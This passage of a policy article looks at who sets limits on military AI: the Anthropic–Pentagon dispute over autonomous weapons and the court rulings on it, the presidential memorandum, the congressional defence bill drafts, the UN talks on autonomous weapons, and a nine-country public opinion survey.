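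The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but insisted on access for everything the law allows. Its best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's chief executive. Another argument is practical: an officer can't phone the supplier in the middle of an attack to ask whether a use counts as autonomous warfare. Lawyers could disagree for weeks about whether the term covers a drone that loses its radio link and has to choose between two trucks its operator had marked.

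If neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon wanted Claude in a fully autonomous weapon, their immediate dispute was over who could rule it out. A contract would have ruled it out more firmly than a statement of present intentions. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. It also called Claude a supply chain risk, which restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work and threatened far more of Anthropic's business than losing the contract would have.

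The government had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August that one was unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that this designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the company said it was considering a further appeal.

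The appeals court decided that a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing allowed the Pentagon to exclude this supplier. That is a separate question from whether a language model should control a weapon.

Even a company that wins in court has limited power over how a military fights. Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare apparently covered only the last step of an attack, leaving the Pentagon free to use Claude to suggest and rank targets for people to approve. The Washington Post reported that US forces did this in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline.

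The Pentagon can also change suppliers, and its AI chief has said that xAI's Grok played a large part in the same air campaign. It could avoid suppliers' conditions more thoroughly by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer might object to how the Pentagon used the model, but could not switch it off.

### The president's memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that it reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements and told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and required annual reviews after that.

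The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

A president can claim the right to set these limits as an elected commander in chief, and can bind the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with a single order. The next president can revoke that order just as easily.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them. He also warned that an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces.

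Supporters of a quick revision have a good point about the pace of the technology. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, says a new policy can be out of date in six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Yearly reviews would help the policy keep up, but the first one doesn't have to be finished in 90 days, and Tan argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating rather than replacing.

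Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. This is more reassuring for American soldiers than for people who live near the fighting, because a commander will quickly stop using a drone that attacks the commander's own troops but may never find out that it has been hitting local farm trucks.

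A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. If the Pentagon wants the policy the official described, the revision would be a good place to state it.

### What Congress proposed

Congress has a claim to set the limits because the Constitution gives it power over military spending and the rules that govern the armed forces. A statute would bind Hegseth and his successors until Congress changed it, and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon. But it legislates slowly and often depends on the Pentagon to find out whether the law is being followed.

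Congress passes most American military legislation in one large defence bill each year. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable parts of the 2026 act. For 2027, the armed services committees of both chambers drafted broader rules.

The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. Most of its language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft also drew on work by Senator Mark Kelly. His provision was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

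The House Armed Services Committee preferred to have the Pentagon write the rules. Its subcommittee draft from May, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, describes this approach in detail.

| | Senate committee's bill, June | House subcommittee's draft, May |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The defense secretary must update policy within a year and classify systems partly by how far people are involved |
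| Intervention | Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, with a fail-safe that allows manual control | The secretary must set "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for intervention and override |
| Records | Systems must keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets | The secretary must set "appropriate" requirements for auditing and tracing decisions |
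| Failures | The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The Pentagon must run a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Nuclear launch | AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | The section on autonomous systems contains no such ban |

The most useful parts of the Senate bill are those that an inspector could check, such as whether a system records why it chose a target and whether an operator can stop it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the existing directive, is much harder to check, and the bill does not say what such judgment would look like. "Ultimate human responsibility" has the same problem, because an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds can be responsible for all of them without having examined any.

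The Senate bill would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Hegseth had already cut that office's staff by about half. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, so Congress would have to restore the money as well as assign the work.

The House draft gives the secretary much more freedom, but it has two strengths. It explicitly covers software that develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks, which the present directive does not treat as a weapon. It would also require the secretary to tell Congress twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. Outsiders have seen little of how the existing review works, so the reports would at least give legislators a list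 of these decisions.

Neither committee tried to slow automation. Under the House draft, the Pentagon need not suspend any current operation or programme while it rewrites the policy. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems. But it also asked the Pentagon to study whether soldiers who rely on AI are losing essential skills, an idea from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton.

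The nuclear ban is clear but narrow. It would leave the launch decision with the president but would not stop software from interpreting radar signals or drafting the list of options. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left out that ban.

Outside groups disagree about how much of this belongs in law. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust limits in the 2027 bill. Horowitz, who was relaxed about the directive, also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force. The argument for leaving the matter to the Pentagon is that a statute cannot easily keep up with the technology. That argument is weak for record-keeping, which a military will need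 whatever the software can do, and stronger for detailed test methods, which might suit only one generation of models.

The House passed its bill on 22 July, and negotiators then agreed on a common text. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released it on 8 December but did not say in its announcement which rules on autonomous weapons had survived. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and on deputy directors for the testing office. The section headings do not show whether the negotiators kept the Senate's rules on human judgment, intervention, records and nuclear launch, or the House's instruction to the secretary.

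The section's effect will depend more on its wording than on its heading. A section requiring each system to record how it chose a target would bind the Pentagon directly, while one requiring the secretary to write an appropriate policy would let Hegseth set the standard. On 8 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

### The UN talks

A treaty might restrain Russia and China, which an American statute cannot do. This gives states acting together a claim to set the limits that no single government has. If two enemies each fear that the other will let its drones choose and attack targets freely, both could be safer under a common limit that neither would accept alone.

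Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

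Many of the states that want a binding treaty want it to ban weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control and to limit the rest, for example by restricting their targets, the area they search and how long they operate. The ICRC has recommended a similar arrangement that includes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For the brigade commander with drones and a river to cross, these limits would turn some precautions that a careful officer takes anyway into obligations.

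Support for international action is broad. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the Assembly's votes are not binding, and the Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text that almost all the others support.

The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules, arguing in earlier talks that existing law is enough. The best case for the American approach is that states which build these weapons might accept shared practices even if they would reject a treaty. A ban signed only by states without such weapons would change little on the battlefield. But five years is a long time in a field where Rounds expects a policy to last six months, and a government can drop a voluntary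 commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can take some encouragement from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its backers negotiated it outside the consensus talks in Geneva, and it helped to reduce the production and use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure when its members feared attack, which is when its limits would matter most.

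A treaty limiting automated force would also be harder to verify than one banning mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for an operator. The parties could agree to keep protected logs and hand them to investigators after a suspected breach. The logs would not reveal secret preparations, but they would make it harder for a government to deny that a weapon had chosen its own target.

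### What people in nine countries accept

Governments and campaigners on all sides claim to speak for the public. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online to find out what people think. They sampled 1,000 people each from the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The polling company Ipsos ran the survey between 28 January and 2 March 2026, so a few people may have answered after the bombing of Iran began.

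Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The average ratings in four of the countries were:

| Use of AI | UK | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.19 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
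| Identify possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Suggest attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

The autonomous weapon came last in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. (The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, although Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place.) People were more comfortable with software that identifies targets for air strikes.

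Opponents of autonomous weapons can also cite the same survey. In these four countries, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was between 6.12 and 6.17 out of 7. Many respondents must therefore have endorsed that principle and still given the autonomous weapon a middling score.

The wording probably explains part of this. The survey described a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which may have made respondents think of a gun protecting a base. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have met more opposition on principle. Of the 1,000 British respondents, 233 did not rate the autonomous weapon, while only 66 did not answer the question about principle, perhaps because it is easier to have a view on machines and death in general than on a particular weapon.

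General attitudes to AI predicted support better than moral objections did. In the researchers' model, each extra point on a seven-point measure of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with a rise of 0.45 points in average support for the six uses. An extra point on a measure of willingness to use military force was associated with a rise of 0.17 points. Principled opposition to autonomous killing had almost no association with average support, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous weapon.

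People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think it too risky for their own country to leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. A survey taken at one time cannot confirm this explanation or show that any of these attitudes caused the others.

The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have more direct experience of these weapons. The results suggest that governments in the nine countries covered have little reason to fear a public revolt over targeting software, but more reason to expect trouble over a weapon that kills without anyone's approval, particularly if voters first hear of it after an accident.
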